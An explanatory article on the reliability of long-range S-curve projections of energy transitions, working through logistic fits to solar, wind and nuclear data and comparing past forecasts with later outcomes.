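# How reliable are long-range S-curve projections of energy transitions?

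## What is projected, and how projections differ

An energy transition is a lasting change in the sources from which a society gets its energy. Coal displaced wood in the nineteenth century, oil and gas gained on coal in the twentieth, and wind and solar power are now growing within the electricity system. Power stations, pipelines and transmission lines last for decades, so governments and companies want to know well in advance how a transition will turn out. Analysts have produced world projections for them since the 1970s. Most are estimates of how much of the world's energy or electricity a source will supply some decades ahead, and many include the year when one source will overtake another.

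Analysts produce these numbers mainly by extrapolation or with energy models. Extrapolation extends a pattern in past data without modelling its causes, most often along an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, passes a midpoint and then slows towards a ceiling. An energy model is a set of equations for costs, demand and policy that the analyst runs forward from stated assumptions. Several projected quantities have nearly the same name, so it helps to establish what a number measures before judging how well either method has done.

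### Shares and crossover dates

The usual quantity is a share, the percentage of total electricity or total energy that one source supplies. Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the annual survey of the energy think tank Ember, put world electricity demand in 2025 at 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). It divides among the sources like this, with the two "about" figures worked out as remainders:

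| Source | Generation in 2025 (TWh) | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10,476 | 33.0% |
| Gas | 6,919 | 21.8% |
| Other fossil fuels, mostly oil | about 840 | 2.6% |
| Hydropower | 4,437 | 14.0% |
| Nuclear | 2,812 | 8.9% |
| Solar | 2,778 | 8.7% |
| Wind | 2,715 | 8.5% |
| Other renewables | about 800 | 2.5% |

Renewables generated 10,730 TWh, or 33.8% of electricity, slightly more than coal. Clean electricity (renewables and nuclear) made up 42.6%, and fossil fuels supplied the remaining 57.4%.

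A crossover date is when one source's share passes another's, or passes a set level such as half. It depends heavily on how the analyst defines the categories. Between 2015 and 2025, the renewable share of electricity rose from 23.0% to 33.8%, and the clean share, which also includes nuclear power, rose from 33.5% to 42.6%. If each kept rising at its average pace, clean electricity would pass half of the total in about 2033 and renewables in about 2040. A straight line is a crude projection, but the seven-year difference comes entirely from whether nuclear power is counted.

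When sources generate nearly the same amount of electricity, a revision to the data can also move a crossover by a year. Solar, wind and nuclear were within 100 TWh of one another in 2025, and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the other standard annual compilation, puts the wind and nuclear shares each a tenth of a percentage point lower than Ember does.

Anyone who projects an energy source's share of generation is also projecting total demand, even if only implicitly, because a source's share can fall while its output grows. Nuclear output reached a record in 2025 while its share fell to the lowest level since the early 1980s. Coal generation was 13% higher than in 2015, but its share dropped from 38.7% to 33.0% because total demand had grown by 32%.

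### Capacity and generation

Many projections of wind and solar are for capacity, the maximum power that the installed equipment can deliver, in gigawatts (GW). Generation is the energy it delivers over a year. Solar equipment generates far less than it would at constant full power. The world added 647 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to Fulghum and colleagues, and that much capacity running at full power all year would produce about 5,670 TWh. All the world's solar panels together produced less than half of that in 2025.

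The ratio of generation to capacity also changes over time, so a projection could be right about how much hydropower capacity is built and still be wrong about how much electricity it generates. Since 2010, world hydropower capacity has grown by 43% but generation by only 29%, so a unit of capacity now generates about a tenth less than in 2010. In Brazil, hydropower plants ran at over 55% of their maximum output in the early 2010s and at around 40% in 2025, partly because of drought.

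Countries also measure solar capacity differently. Some report the rated output of the panels (direct current, DC) and others the maximum the plant can feed into the grid (alternating current, AC). The DC figure is typically 1.2 to 1.3 times the AC figure. India's 37.9 GW of new solar in 2025 is an AC figure and the world's 647 GW is a DC figure, so comparing them without converting can introduce an error of about a quarter before any forecasting begins.

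### Electricity and primary energy

Electricity makes up only about 22% of the energy that reaches final users, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026). The older world projections mostly deal with primary energy, which is energy as it enters the system, before losses in power stations and engines. For coal, this is the heat content of the fuel. Wind and sunlight have no fuel to weigh, so statisticians need a rule for counting them as primary energy, and the choice of rule changes the result a good deal.

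Solar's share of primary energy depends on the accounting method, even when the physical energy system is the same. Suppose a country gets one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity each from coal, gas and solar. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, use round figures of 3 kWh of coal and 2 kWh of gas for the fuel burned, with the energy not converted to electricity lost as waste heat. The physical energy content method counts solar as the electricity it delivers, so primary energy is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 kWh and solar's share is one-sixth. The substitution method counts solar as the fuel that a fossil plant would have burned to make the same electricity. At an efficiency of 40%, that is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 kWh, so the total is 7.5 kWh and solar's share is one-third, the same as its share of the electricity.

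Under the first rule, the 5,493 TWh that wind and solar generated worldwide in 2025 counts as about 20 exajoules (one exajoule is roughly 278 TWh). That is 3.3% of the Energy Institute's total of 600 exajoules, although wind and solar supplied 17.3% of electricity. Dividing wind, solar, hydropower and nuclear output by 0.4 instead would raise the wind and solar share of the total to between 7% and 8%.

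The physical content method counts nuclear power as the heat its reactors produce, which is about three times their electricity output. Wind and solar generated almost twice as much electricity as nuclear in 2025, but nuclear is still well ahead of them in that year's primary energy accounts, at 31 exajoules.

There are decent arguments for both the substitution method and the physical method. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose statistics and outlooks much of the field relies on, once used substitution and gave it up. The IEA's *Understanding and using the Energy Balance* (2017) explains that the conversion factor was arbitrary and added nonexistent losses to the accounts. Evans and Nam stress the drawback of the physical method, which puts fossil fuels at 86.2% of world supply in 2025 even though about two-thirds of all primary energy is lost before it does anything useful. A cleaner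 system would not have to replace the lost energy. Tracking a transition by shares of electricity avoids the problem altogether, and the IEA advises readers to look at those shares as well.

The Energy Institute dropped the substitution method only in 2025, and it applied the new method to its whole historical series. If you compare a projection made under the old convention with today's tables, wind and solar will appear to fall well short of it solely because the accounting changed.

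### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Projections also differ in what their makers claim. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, cites a distinction between a prediction, which is a statement that something will happen, and a projection, which is a statement that it could happen under certain conditions. A scenario is a future modelled from stated assumptions, usually with no probability attached. These terms are often used loosely, though. Paltsev later treats "forecast" and "outlook" as synonyms of "scenario", and the IEA uses "forecast" for its electricity outlook to 2030 but presents its longer-range work as scenarios.

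The more important distinction is between descriptive and normative scenarios. Descriptive scenarios try to trace a likely future from present trends and policies, while normative scenarios start from a goal and work out what would have to happen to reach it. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of 2015 had both kinds. As Paltsev describes them, the Current Policies Scenario assumed that policies adopted by mid-2015 would continue unchanged, and the New Policies Scenario, the central one, added those that governments were planning. The 450 Scenario assumed whatever policies would hold global warming to two degrees Celsius. If the world burns more coal than in the 450 Scenario, it has missed a target, which is different from a forecasting error. Paltsev notes that policymakers often want a single number, and the central scenario provides one. A gap between that scenario and events is therefore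 harder to excuse, even when the publisher warns that the scenario is not a prediction.

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, published scenarios of world energy up to 2030 that drew fierce criticism. Schrattenholzer, who had helped build the scenarios, checked them in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993). In the foreword, Nebojsa Nakicenovic attributes much of the dispute to modellers and critics who did not distinguish normative from descriptive scenarios. The team had meant its scenarios as descriptive, and went further than most by giving even odds that world energy demand would fall between its High and Low cases. Stating such odds makes it possible to test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often outcomes fall inside the stated range.

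A projection's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it refers to, so a 1994 outlook for 2010 has a horizon of 16 years. In a hindcast, an analyst tests a method by giving it only the data up to some past year and comparing the output with what followed. For example, an analyst could give a method data on solar generation up to 2015 and see how close it comes to the 2,778 TWh generated in 2025. Hindcasts are easy to run and let an analyst try one method on many cases. But they are weaker evidence than projections published at the time, because the analyst already knows the outcome and may unintentionally choose a method that fits it.

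### Why analysts expect an S-curve

A new energy source starts out expensive and unfamiliar. As manufacturers build more of it, they learn to make it more cheaply, and the lower price opens new markets, so they build more. Solar panel prices fell by 90% between 2015 and 2024. Adoption also spreads through imitation, as buyers copy neighbours, banks get used to lending, and governments copy each other's policies. While these forces dominate, growth in one year leads to more growth the next.

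Later the growth runs into limits. A share cannot exceed 100%, and most sources stop far below that. Developers use up the best sites, and new solar plants deliver most of their power at midday, when earlier plants have already pushed the price down. Grid connections become scarce. Owners of existing plants and people living near proposed ones oppose new projects. Growth slows, and the curve flattens at a level called the ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, which is symmetric about its midpoint, so growth slows at the same rate as it sped up.

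A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, or inflection point, after which yearly additions shrink. World solar generation shows no sign of having reached that point. According to Fulghum and colleagues, it rose by 155 TWh in 2020, 331 in 2023, 479 in 2024 and 636 in 2025. The evidence for wind is less clear. Its largest yearly rise in generation was 265 TWh in 2021, and the rise in 2025 was 205 TWh, which could mean that wind has passed its midpoint. But 2025 was also a record year for new wind capacity, at 167 GW, and low wind speeds had cut output in parts of Europe. A curve fitted to generation might well place wind in a different half of its transition than a curve fitted to capacity.

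The reasoning behind the S-curve gives good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but it doesn't show when or at what level, and that level can change. For example, batteries now relax one of the limits above by storing midday solar power for the evening. The batteries installed worldwide in 2025 could shift about 14% of that year's new solar generation to other hours, and in Chile and Australia the share was over half.

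A long projection can therefore be wrong about the speed of growth or about the level at which growth stops. Solar generation grew by an average of 27% a year from 2015 to 2025, from 256 TWh to 2,778 TWh. An analyst who had assumed 15% would have projected about 1,040 TWh, little more than a third of the true figure. An error in the ceiling can stay hidden for much longer, because a curve still far below its ceiling looks much the same whatever the ceiling is. Schrattenholzer judged IIASA's Low scenario for nuclear power to be between accurate and somewhat too low through the 1980s. But the scenario's figure for 2020 was at least three times the median forecast that analysts were making for that year by 1992, and nuclear generation in 2025 was only 3% higher than in 2010.

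## Fitting an S-curve to an unfinished transition

To fit an S-curve to an unfinished transition, an analyst has to use the early part of the curve to estimate where it will level off. The logistic curve is the simplest case, and its algebra shows which features the analyst can estimate from early data.

### The logistic curve

Let y be a source's share and t the time in years. With nothing to hold it back, the share would grow in proportion to its present size, dy/dt = ky, which gives exponential growth. The logistic equation multiplies this by the fraction of the ceiling L that is still unfilled:

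dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

The factor in brackets is the damping term. It is close to 1 while the share is small, and falls to one-half when the share is half its ceiling and to zero at the ceiling.

To solve the equation, put everything containing y on one side. Since 1/[y(1 − y/L)] equals 1/y + 1/(L − y), integrating gives ln y − ln(L − y) = kt plus a constant. Writing the constant as −kt₀ turns this into

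ln(y/(L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

and solving for y gives the usual formula:

y(t) = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

The curve has three parameters: the ceiling L, the midpoint date t₀ and the growth constant k. At t₀ the share reaches L/2 and is rising fastest, at a rate of kL/4 a year. Early on, the share multiplies by about exp(k) each year, so a k of 0.22 means growth of roughly 25% a year.

The growth constant also determines how long the transition takes. The ratio y/(L − y) is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so the logarithm of this ratio rises by ln 81, or about 4.39, between those points. Since it rises by k every year, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln(81)/k years. For a k of 0.22 that is about 20 years, whether the ceiling is 5% or 95%.

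The logarithmic version of the equation turns the S-curve into a straight line with slope k. An analyst can plot ln(y/(L − y)) against time, draw a line through the points and extend it, but must choose L before plotting.

### Three ceilings for solar power

Solar supplied 1.07% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 8.76% in 2025, according to the Ember data tabulated in Pew Research Center's *How global energy production is changing in 6 charts* (2026). (The second figure is a hair above the 8.7% given earlier, which makes no difference here.) Once L is chosen, two points are enough to fix a logistic curve. With a ceiling of 40%, ln(y/(L − y)) is −3.594 in 2015 and −1.272 in 2025. It rose by 2.32 in ten years, so k is 0.232, and it will reach zero, the midpoint, 5.5 years after 2025. The same steps for ceilings of 20% and 80% give:

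| Ceiling | k | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Share in 2022 | Share in 2030 | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.262 | 2026.0 | 16.7 | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 40% | 0.232 | 2030.5 | 18.9 | 4.9% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| 80% | 0.221 | 2034.5 | 19.9 | 4.8% | 21.6% | 61.6% |

All three curves pass through the 2015 and 2025 figures and differ by less than half a percentage point in 2022, but by 2040 they are 42 points apart. The ceiling varies fourfold across the table while k varies by less than a fifth, so the data constrain the speed of the transition considerably but its final size very little.

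The logistic curve with a 20% ceiling never rises by more than kL/4, or 1.3 percentage points a year, but solar gained 1.8 points in 2025. That is good evidence against this curve, though a 20% ceiling remains possible if growth stays fast and then stops more abruptly than a logistic curve allows.

The 40% and 80% curves are much harder to tell apart. In 2022 they differ by 0.13 points, and each misses the actual share of 4.61% by more than that. For 2025 they imply that the share grows by about 20% and 22%. Actual yearly growth over the decade ranged from 17% to 32%, so a two-point difference is too small to detect amid ordinary year-to-year variation.

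### Why early data fix the speed but not the ceiling

While the share y is much smaller than the ceiling L, ln(y/(L − y)) is almost equal to ln y − ln L. Doubling the assumed ceiling therefore moves every point on the straight-line plot down by about ln 2 and leaves the slope almost unchanged. The points still look straight, so the analyst can't tell from the plot that the ceiling is wrong. They start to bend away from the line only when the share gets close to the true ceiling.

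Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) generalize this argument in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). They write growth as k · H(y) · y, where H is any damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data mostly describe k and contain little or no information about the ceiling, which depends on how H behaves late in the process.

They then construct a case in which the early data contain no information about the ceiling. H stays at exactly 1 until the share reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero, so growth is purely exponential up to the halfway point. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 all follow the same path until each reaches half its own ceiling, and even an infinite number of error-free measurements taken before then could not separate them. If solar behaved like this, a perfect exponential record up to 2025 would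 be consistent with every ceiling above 17.5%.

A true logistic curve is somewhat easier to fit. Its damping starts immediately, if weakly, so three error-free points determine all three parameters. But real data have errors, and an analyst estimates the damping by dividing the observed growth by ky, both of which are noisy. Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Aidan Daly and others on how sensitive a growth model is to each parameter. Early in the curve, the data constrain k but barely constrain L, while after the inflection point they constrain L but not k.

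If the data hold no information about the ceiling, fitting a logistic curve still produces an estimate of it, but that estimate comes from the assumed shape. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". They illustrate this with two simulated epidemics, each in a population where 10% of people differ from the other 90% in immunity and incubation time. The epidemics have different settings, but their case counts match for 18 days before diverging widely. A forecaster on day 18 should have made the same forecast for both. An energy transition could easily have this structure. If the countries that adopt a source first have sunnier weather or more flexible grids than those that follow, the early data describe only the early adopters.

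### The pull of the midpoint towards the present

A poorly determined ceiling tends to come out too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak and fitted a new logistic curve each time more cases came in. The fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast, moving later as that date did, until the outbreak passed its actual inflection point. Fitted ceilings likewise tend towards twice the current level, which is the same error, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint.

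Solar's record shows something similar. Three equally spaced points determine a logistic curve, so one can take the share in the latest year available, three years earlier and six years earlier, and solve for the ceiling:

| Latest year | Years used | Fitted ceiling | Fitted midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2015, 2018, 2021 | 7.4% | 2020.9 |
| 2022 | 2016, 2019, 2022 | 13.2% | 2024.4 |
| 2023 | 2017, 2020, 2023 | 34.2% | 2030.6 |
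| 2024 | 2018, 2021, 2024 | none | none |
| 2025 | 2019, 2022, 2025 | none | none |

With data up to 2021, the fitted ceiling is almost exactly twice solar's share that year, which was 3.73%, and the midpoint falls within weeks of the latest data point. That curve projects a share of 5.7% for 2025, but the true share was 8.76%, already above the fitted ceiling. The projection was too low because solar's share grew by only 17% in 2021, a slow year. With data up to 2023, the fitted ceiling is more than four times as high. With data up to 2024 or later, no logistic curve fits, because the share grew by a larger percentage in the second three years than in the first, whereas percentage growth on a logistic curve always slows.

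Analysts normally fit all the years together by least squares, which probably gives steadier results, but they still infer the ceiling from small changes in the growth rate.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis also warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that errors in the data make the bias worse. Modis is a physicist and consultant who has spent decades forecasting with logistic curves. He estimated in the paper that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of them, and he regards logistic growth as a natural law. He and Sandberg's group disagree about whether the method is useful for forecasting, so their agreement about the bias carries some weight.

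The bias matters because people often act on the estimated midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of "peak oil", the date at which world oil production would start to decline. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that the world peak would come between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising. Not all of them fitted an S-curve directly, so the record isn't a clean test of the method, but the errors are in the direction expected from the simulations.

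### Exponential, Gompertz and Bass curves

The discussion so far assumes a logistic curve, but there are many other S-curves. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that growth curves were still among the most popular methods. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Three alternatives to the logistic are common.

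The exponential curve is the logistic without its damping term. It has no ceiling, so it can't describe a whole transition, but it may closely approximate the growth of a source still far below its ceiling.

The Gompertz curve, y(t) = L · exp(−exp(−b(t − t₀))), has a ceiling L but is not symmetric. Its inflection point comes at L/e, about 37% of the ceiling, and growth then slows over a long period. Percentage growth falls steadily from the start, whereas a logistic curve begins with a long stretch of nearly constant percentage growth.

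The Bass model comes from marketing, where Albers describes it as the dominant model of how innovations spread. It has two kinds of buyer. Some adopt independently, at a rate p, and others imitate earlier adopters, at a rate q:

dy/dt = (p + q · y/L) · (L − y)

If p is zero, this is the logistic equation with k equal to q. If p is positive, the curve is a logistic shifted downwards, so it starts from zero on a definite launch date and its inflection point is slightly below half the ceiling.

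Here are all four curves, drawn through the same solar figures for 2015 and 2025. The ceiling is 80% for the three curves that have one, and p is one-hundredth of q in the Bass curve.

| Curve | Growth equation | Level at inflection | Share in 2022 | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = ky | none | 4.7% | 205% |
| Logistic | dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L) | 50% of ceiling | 4.8% | 62% |
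| Bass | dy/dt = (p + qy/L)(L − y) | 49.5% of ceiling | 5.2% | 51% |
| Gompertz | dy/dt = by · ln(L/y) | 37% of ceiling | 5.4% | 36% |

Even if analysts knew that solar's share would level off at 80%, their projection for 2040 would still range from 36% to 62% depending on the curve they chose. The actual share in 2022 was 4.61%, which counts against the Gompertz curve and makes the exponential the best fit of the four. But the exponential is the one curve that must be wrong, because it passes 100% in 2036.

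In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models that other researchers had recommended for forecasting technologies, and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then generated artificial data from known processes and checked whether the usual criteria, how well a model fits the data and how stable the fitted model is, pointed to the right model. They found that it was easier to identify a class of possible models than the best single model. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, they conclude that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

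As in the solar example, the candidate curves nearly coincide over the years already observed, which are the only years a measure of fit can score. They differ widely only in later years. Checking whether a fit stays stable as new data arrive helps somewhat more, because it can expose a bad model before its projections can be tested. The logistic ceiling fitted to solar went from 7% to 34% between 2021 and 2023, so it would have failed any such check.

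A more flexible curve doesn't avoid the problem. *Analytical growth equations and their Genstat 5 equivalents* (Heinen, 1999) compares growth equations including the Richards curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the inflection point come at different fractions of the ceiling. With this curve, the analyst has to estimate four parameters from data that are barely enough to estimate two.

### How much of the curve has to be visible

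If the true process is logistic, one can work out how large the error in a fitted ceiling should be. Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, did this by simulation. They fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data, varying the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated the errors in L, k and t₀. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%.)

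Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied these tables to energy data ending in 2017 or early 2018:

| Quantity | Portion of curve seen | Error in ceiling | Error in midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking, cumulative | 30% | ±30% | ±1.5 years | 95% |
| World energy consumption per year | 70% | ±14% | ±3 years | 90% |
| US oil from conventional wells, cumulative | 85% | ±2.8% | ±3 months | 95% |

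The rows aren't strictly comparable, since their confidence levels and the noise in their data differ, but they follow the pattern the theory predicts. Analysts can estimate the ceiling closely from data that cover most of the curve, but not from data that cover less than a third of it.

These error ranges, even at 30%, are probably too narrow for an unfinished transition. To use the tables, an analyst must know how much of the curve the data cover, which depends on the unknown ceiling. Solar's share in 2025 was 44% of a 20% ceiling, but only 11% of an 80% ceiling. If the fit puts the ceiling too low, it also overstates how much of the curve is visible, and the tables then give a narrow range around the wrong ceiling. The solar fit for 2021 implied that half the curve was already visible. A 20% margin on its 7.4% ceiling would have allowed at most 8.8%, which solar reached in 2025 while its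 growth was still accelerating.

The tables are also valid only if the process is logistic and stays that way. US oil production followed Modis's fitted curve closely until about 2008, when the curve was 80% complete. Then fracking expanded and production rose far above the curve. Modis treats fracking as a "mutation" and gives it a separate logistic curve, which fits the data well in hindsight. But a forecaster in 2008 with an excellent fit and a small calculated error would still have badly underestimated total US oil production.

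Modis replies to such objections that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the sorts of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. For example, a competitor's new product is natural if competitors have launched new products before. This condition is reasonable but difficult to apply in advance. Cheaper drilling methods had also appeared before 2008, and it became clear only later that this one was different.

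### Remedies and their assumptions

The most common remedy is to set the ceiling using evidence other than the data being fitted. An analyst might estimate how much solar power a grid can absorb, set L at that level, and fit only k and t₀ to the data. This works well if the limit is real and permanent. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a process has passed a third of its ceiling. They accept the rule only where independent evidence establishes the ceiling, and note that the ceilings estimated in the study that proposed it, on Covid-19 cases, were far too low.

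For a share of electricity, any ceiling below 100% is a judgement about grids, costs and politics. Such judgements can change, and batteries are already changing them for solar. The three-ceiling example fixed the ceiling, L, before fitting the curve, so its results for 2040 largely reflect the assumed ceilings.

Some evidence is more favorable to ceilings estimated from data. Meade and Islam's *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001) concludes that forecasts using a fixed ceiling estimated this way are hard for other methods to beat. However, they could still be inaccurate, because this finding only compares them with other methods.

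Some rival models add causes to the curve, such as policy or competition from other sources. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey with many contributors, describes one that Mariangela Guidolin and Renato Guseo applied to nuclear power competing with wind and solar in Germany. The survey notes that such models need a lot of parameters relative to the available data when there are many competitors. Their forecasts may also depend on future policies, which the forecaster doesn't know.

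Outside knowledge of the growth constant might help instead. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by drawing five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimating the ceiling, and repeating the exercise 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth constant as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value, so supplying it removed most of the bias. But it also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19, which suggests that a single forecast would have been about as far off either way. They had also assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, which few energy forecasters would know enough to do.

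Modis corrects for the low-ceiling bias. He fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent years heavily. This assumes that the bias is always downwards and that the highest fit isn't absurd, and he says the forecaster must use judgement. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. The method would also have worked poorly for solar in 2025, when the most recent data implied no ceiling.

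Meade and Islam propose combining several curves instead of choosing one. In their simulations, combined forecasts tended to do better than the individual models, presumably because some models erred high and others low. Averaging the logistic and Gompertz curves for solar would give about 49% in 2040. This is a sensible hedge between the two shapes, but it does not protect against a wrong ceiling, because both curves assume 80%. Averaging would help with that only if the models had different ceilings, chosen for independent reasons.

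Sandberg and colleagues advise against forecasting from such fits, but they also suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, since governments and companies must still make decisions. The 7.4% ceiling fitted to solar's share in 2021 would have been correct as a lower bound. This suggestion assumes that limits don't slow growth much while the source is still small; if they do, the fitted ceiling could be an upper bound instead. One can also treat a fitted midpoint as a lower bound, but a planner would learn only that the inflection point may not have arrived yet.

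## Curve fits for nuclear, wind and solar checked against later data

Projections for single technologies are the easiest to check because each gives a number for one source at one date. Nuclear power has the longest record, but analysts have also fitted both logistic and exponential curves to wind and solar, and those fits can now be checked against a decade of later data.

### Nuclear capacity in 2000

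In 1975, Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, set out projections for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, a different body from the IEA). They expected the world to have about 92 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of that year and, in their reference case, 3,600 GW by 2000. They also gave a range from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Actual capacity, as listed by Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (2017), was far lower:

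| Year | IAEA reference case (GW) | AEC range (GW) | Actual (GW) | Reference case ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 198–269 | 133 | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 | 521–695 | 246 | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 1,355 | 1,050–1,475 | 318 | 4.3 |
| 2000 | 3,600 | 2,450–3,950 | 350 | 10.3 |

The forecasters expected growth to slow, but much later than it did. In their reference case, growth falls from 23% a year in the late 1970s to 10% a year in the 1990s.

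Goodman and Krymm based these numbers on estimates by national experts for the industrial countries, a market survey for the developing countries, and official plans, where they could get them, for the centrally planned economies. They did not fit a curve. The 3,600 GW was therefore largely a sum of what governments and utilities hoped to build.

Those hopes rested on forecasts of electricity demand that were much too high. The reference case puts nuclear power at close to 40% of all electric capacity in 2000, which implies a total capacity of about 9,000 GW. Even in 2025 the world had only about 10,400 GW of power plants of all kinds, according to *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). In France, the 1973 report that launched the country's large nuclear programme predicted demand of 750 TWh in 2000. Actual demand was about 430 TWh, according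 to the French association Global Chance. The IAEA (1989) explained that slower growth in demand led the industrial countries to cancel or delay planned plants.

But demand explains only part of the error. If forecasters had overestimated world demand by 75%, as they did in France, correcting for it would cut the reference case to about 2,060 GW, still almost six times the capacity that existed in 2000. The rest of the error came from overestimating nuclear power's share. The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) describes a considerable slowdown after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The world added 301 GW in the 1970s and 1980s and only 31 GW in the 1990s. Goodman and Krymm had foreseen many of the obstacles, including high interest rates, licensing delays and public opposition, but they wrote that several could not yet be quantified.

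There was some warning that the forecasts were unreliable. American forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the US would have in 1980 rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW by 1974.

A logistic curve would not have helped in 1975. Capacity had grown 3.2-fold between 1965 and 1970 and 4.5-fold between 1970 and 1975, and no logistic curve passes through figures that accelerate like that. One can repeat the three-point calculation used earlier for solar, with the five-yearly nuclear figures that Hansen and colleagues list:

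| Latest year | Years used | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1965, 1970, 1975 | none |
| 1980 | 1970, 1975, 1980 | 152 GW |
| 1985 | 1975, 1980, 1985 | none |
| 1990 | 1980, 1985, 1990 | 356 GW |

The fit gives the correct ceiling only when the 1990 figure is included, after growth had visibly slowed. Hansen and colleagues do better, reporting a ceiling within 20% of the eventual level using only data from before 1985. A fit that gives weight to the earliest years could produce this result, but it looks fragile, since capacity grew by the same 85% in each of the two five-year periods up to 1985. Nuclear's history is a reason for caution about solar, whose latest data also imply no ceiling. In 1975, nuclear power was already at about a fifth of the level where it would stall.

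In retrospect, a logistic curve describes nuclear capacity very well. Hansen and colleagues put the ceiling at 364 to 376 GW, and 377 GW was in operation at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. Output kept rising longer than capacity because plants ran closer to their maximum output, averaging 81% of it in 2005, up from 68% in 1990. Even so, after nuclear generation doubled between 1980 and 1985, from 692 to 1,402 TWh by the IAEA's count, it took 40 years to double again.

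### Wind and solar in 2015: the logistic fits

Hansen and colleagues applied the same method to wind and solar. They fitted logistic curves by least squares to data ending in 2015, when the world had 433 GW of wind and 229 GW of solar. In a more optimistic version, they added the industries' own forecasts up to 2020. The capacities for 2025 come from IRENA's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026).

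| Series | Fitted ceiling, 95% range (GW) | Fitted midpoint | Capacity at end of 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 314–397 | 2013–2014 | 2,392 |
| Solar, with industry forecasts | 665–851 | 2017–2018 | 2,392 |
| Wind | 640–832 | 2013–2015 | 1,291 |
| Wind, with industry forecasts | 887–984 | 2015–2016 | 1,291 |
| Wind and solar as one series | 1,218–1,633 | 2015–2017 | 3,683 |

They concluded that wind and solar together would level off at about 1,600 GW around 2030, or 1,800 GW in the most optimistic case, and called this an early warning for climate policy. By the end of 2025 the two had reached 3,683 GW. Solar alone had reached about 1,880 GW a year earlier, more than the optimistic figure for both combined.

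The world added 647 GW of solar in 2025 by Ember's count, or 511 GW by IRENA's, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). The gap is about the size of the difference between DC and AC ratings, which probably explains most of it. Either figure for that single year exceeds the fitted ceiling on total installed solar capacity.

The fits themselves showed signs of being unreliable. Every midpoint based on actual data falls within about two years of the last data point, a bias that early logistic fits usually show. The separate ceilings for wind and solar, taken at the middle of their ranges, add up to about 1,090 GW, but fitting the same data as one series gives about 1,430 GW. Adding five years of fairly cautious industry forecasts doubled solar's ceiling.

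Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, reanalysed the question and objected to the use of ordinary least squares. That method minimizes the error in gigawatts, so the last few years, which have by far the largest values, dominate the fit. Random fluctuations in a growing market are roughly proportional to its size, so Rypdal fitted the logarithms of the data instead, which gives early and late years similar weight. For solar generation up to 2016, the fit kept improving as the assumed ceiling rose from 550 TWh to a million TWh, so the best-fitting logistic curve had no ceiling.

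The correction did not help for wind. The logarithmic fit had a clear optimum, but its ceiling was less than 50% above the 2016 level, and wind capacity has tripled since 2015. Rypdal thought this ceiling was unrealistically low, mainly because it was only half the level in even a pessimistic IEA scenario.

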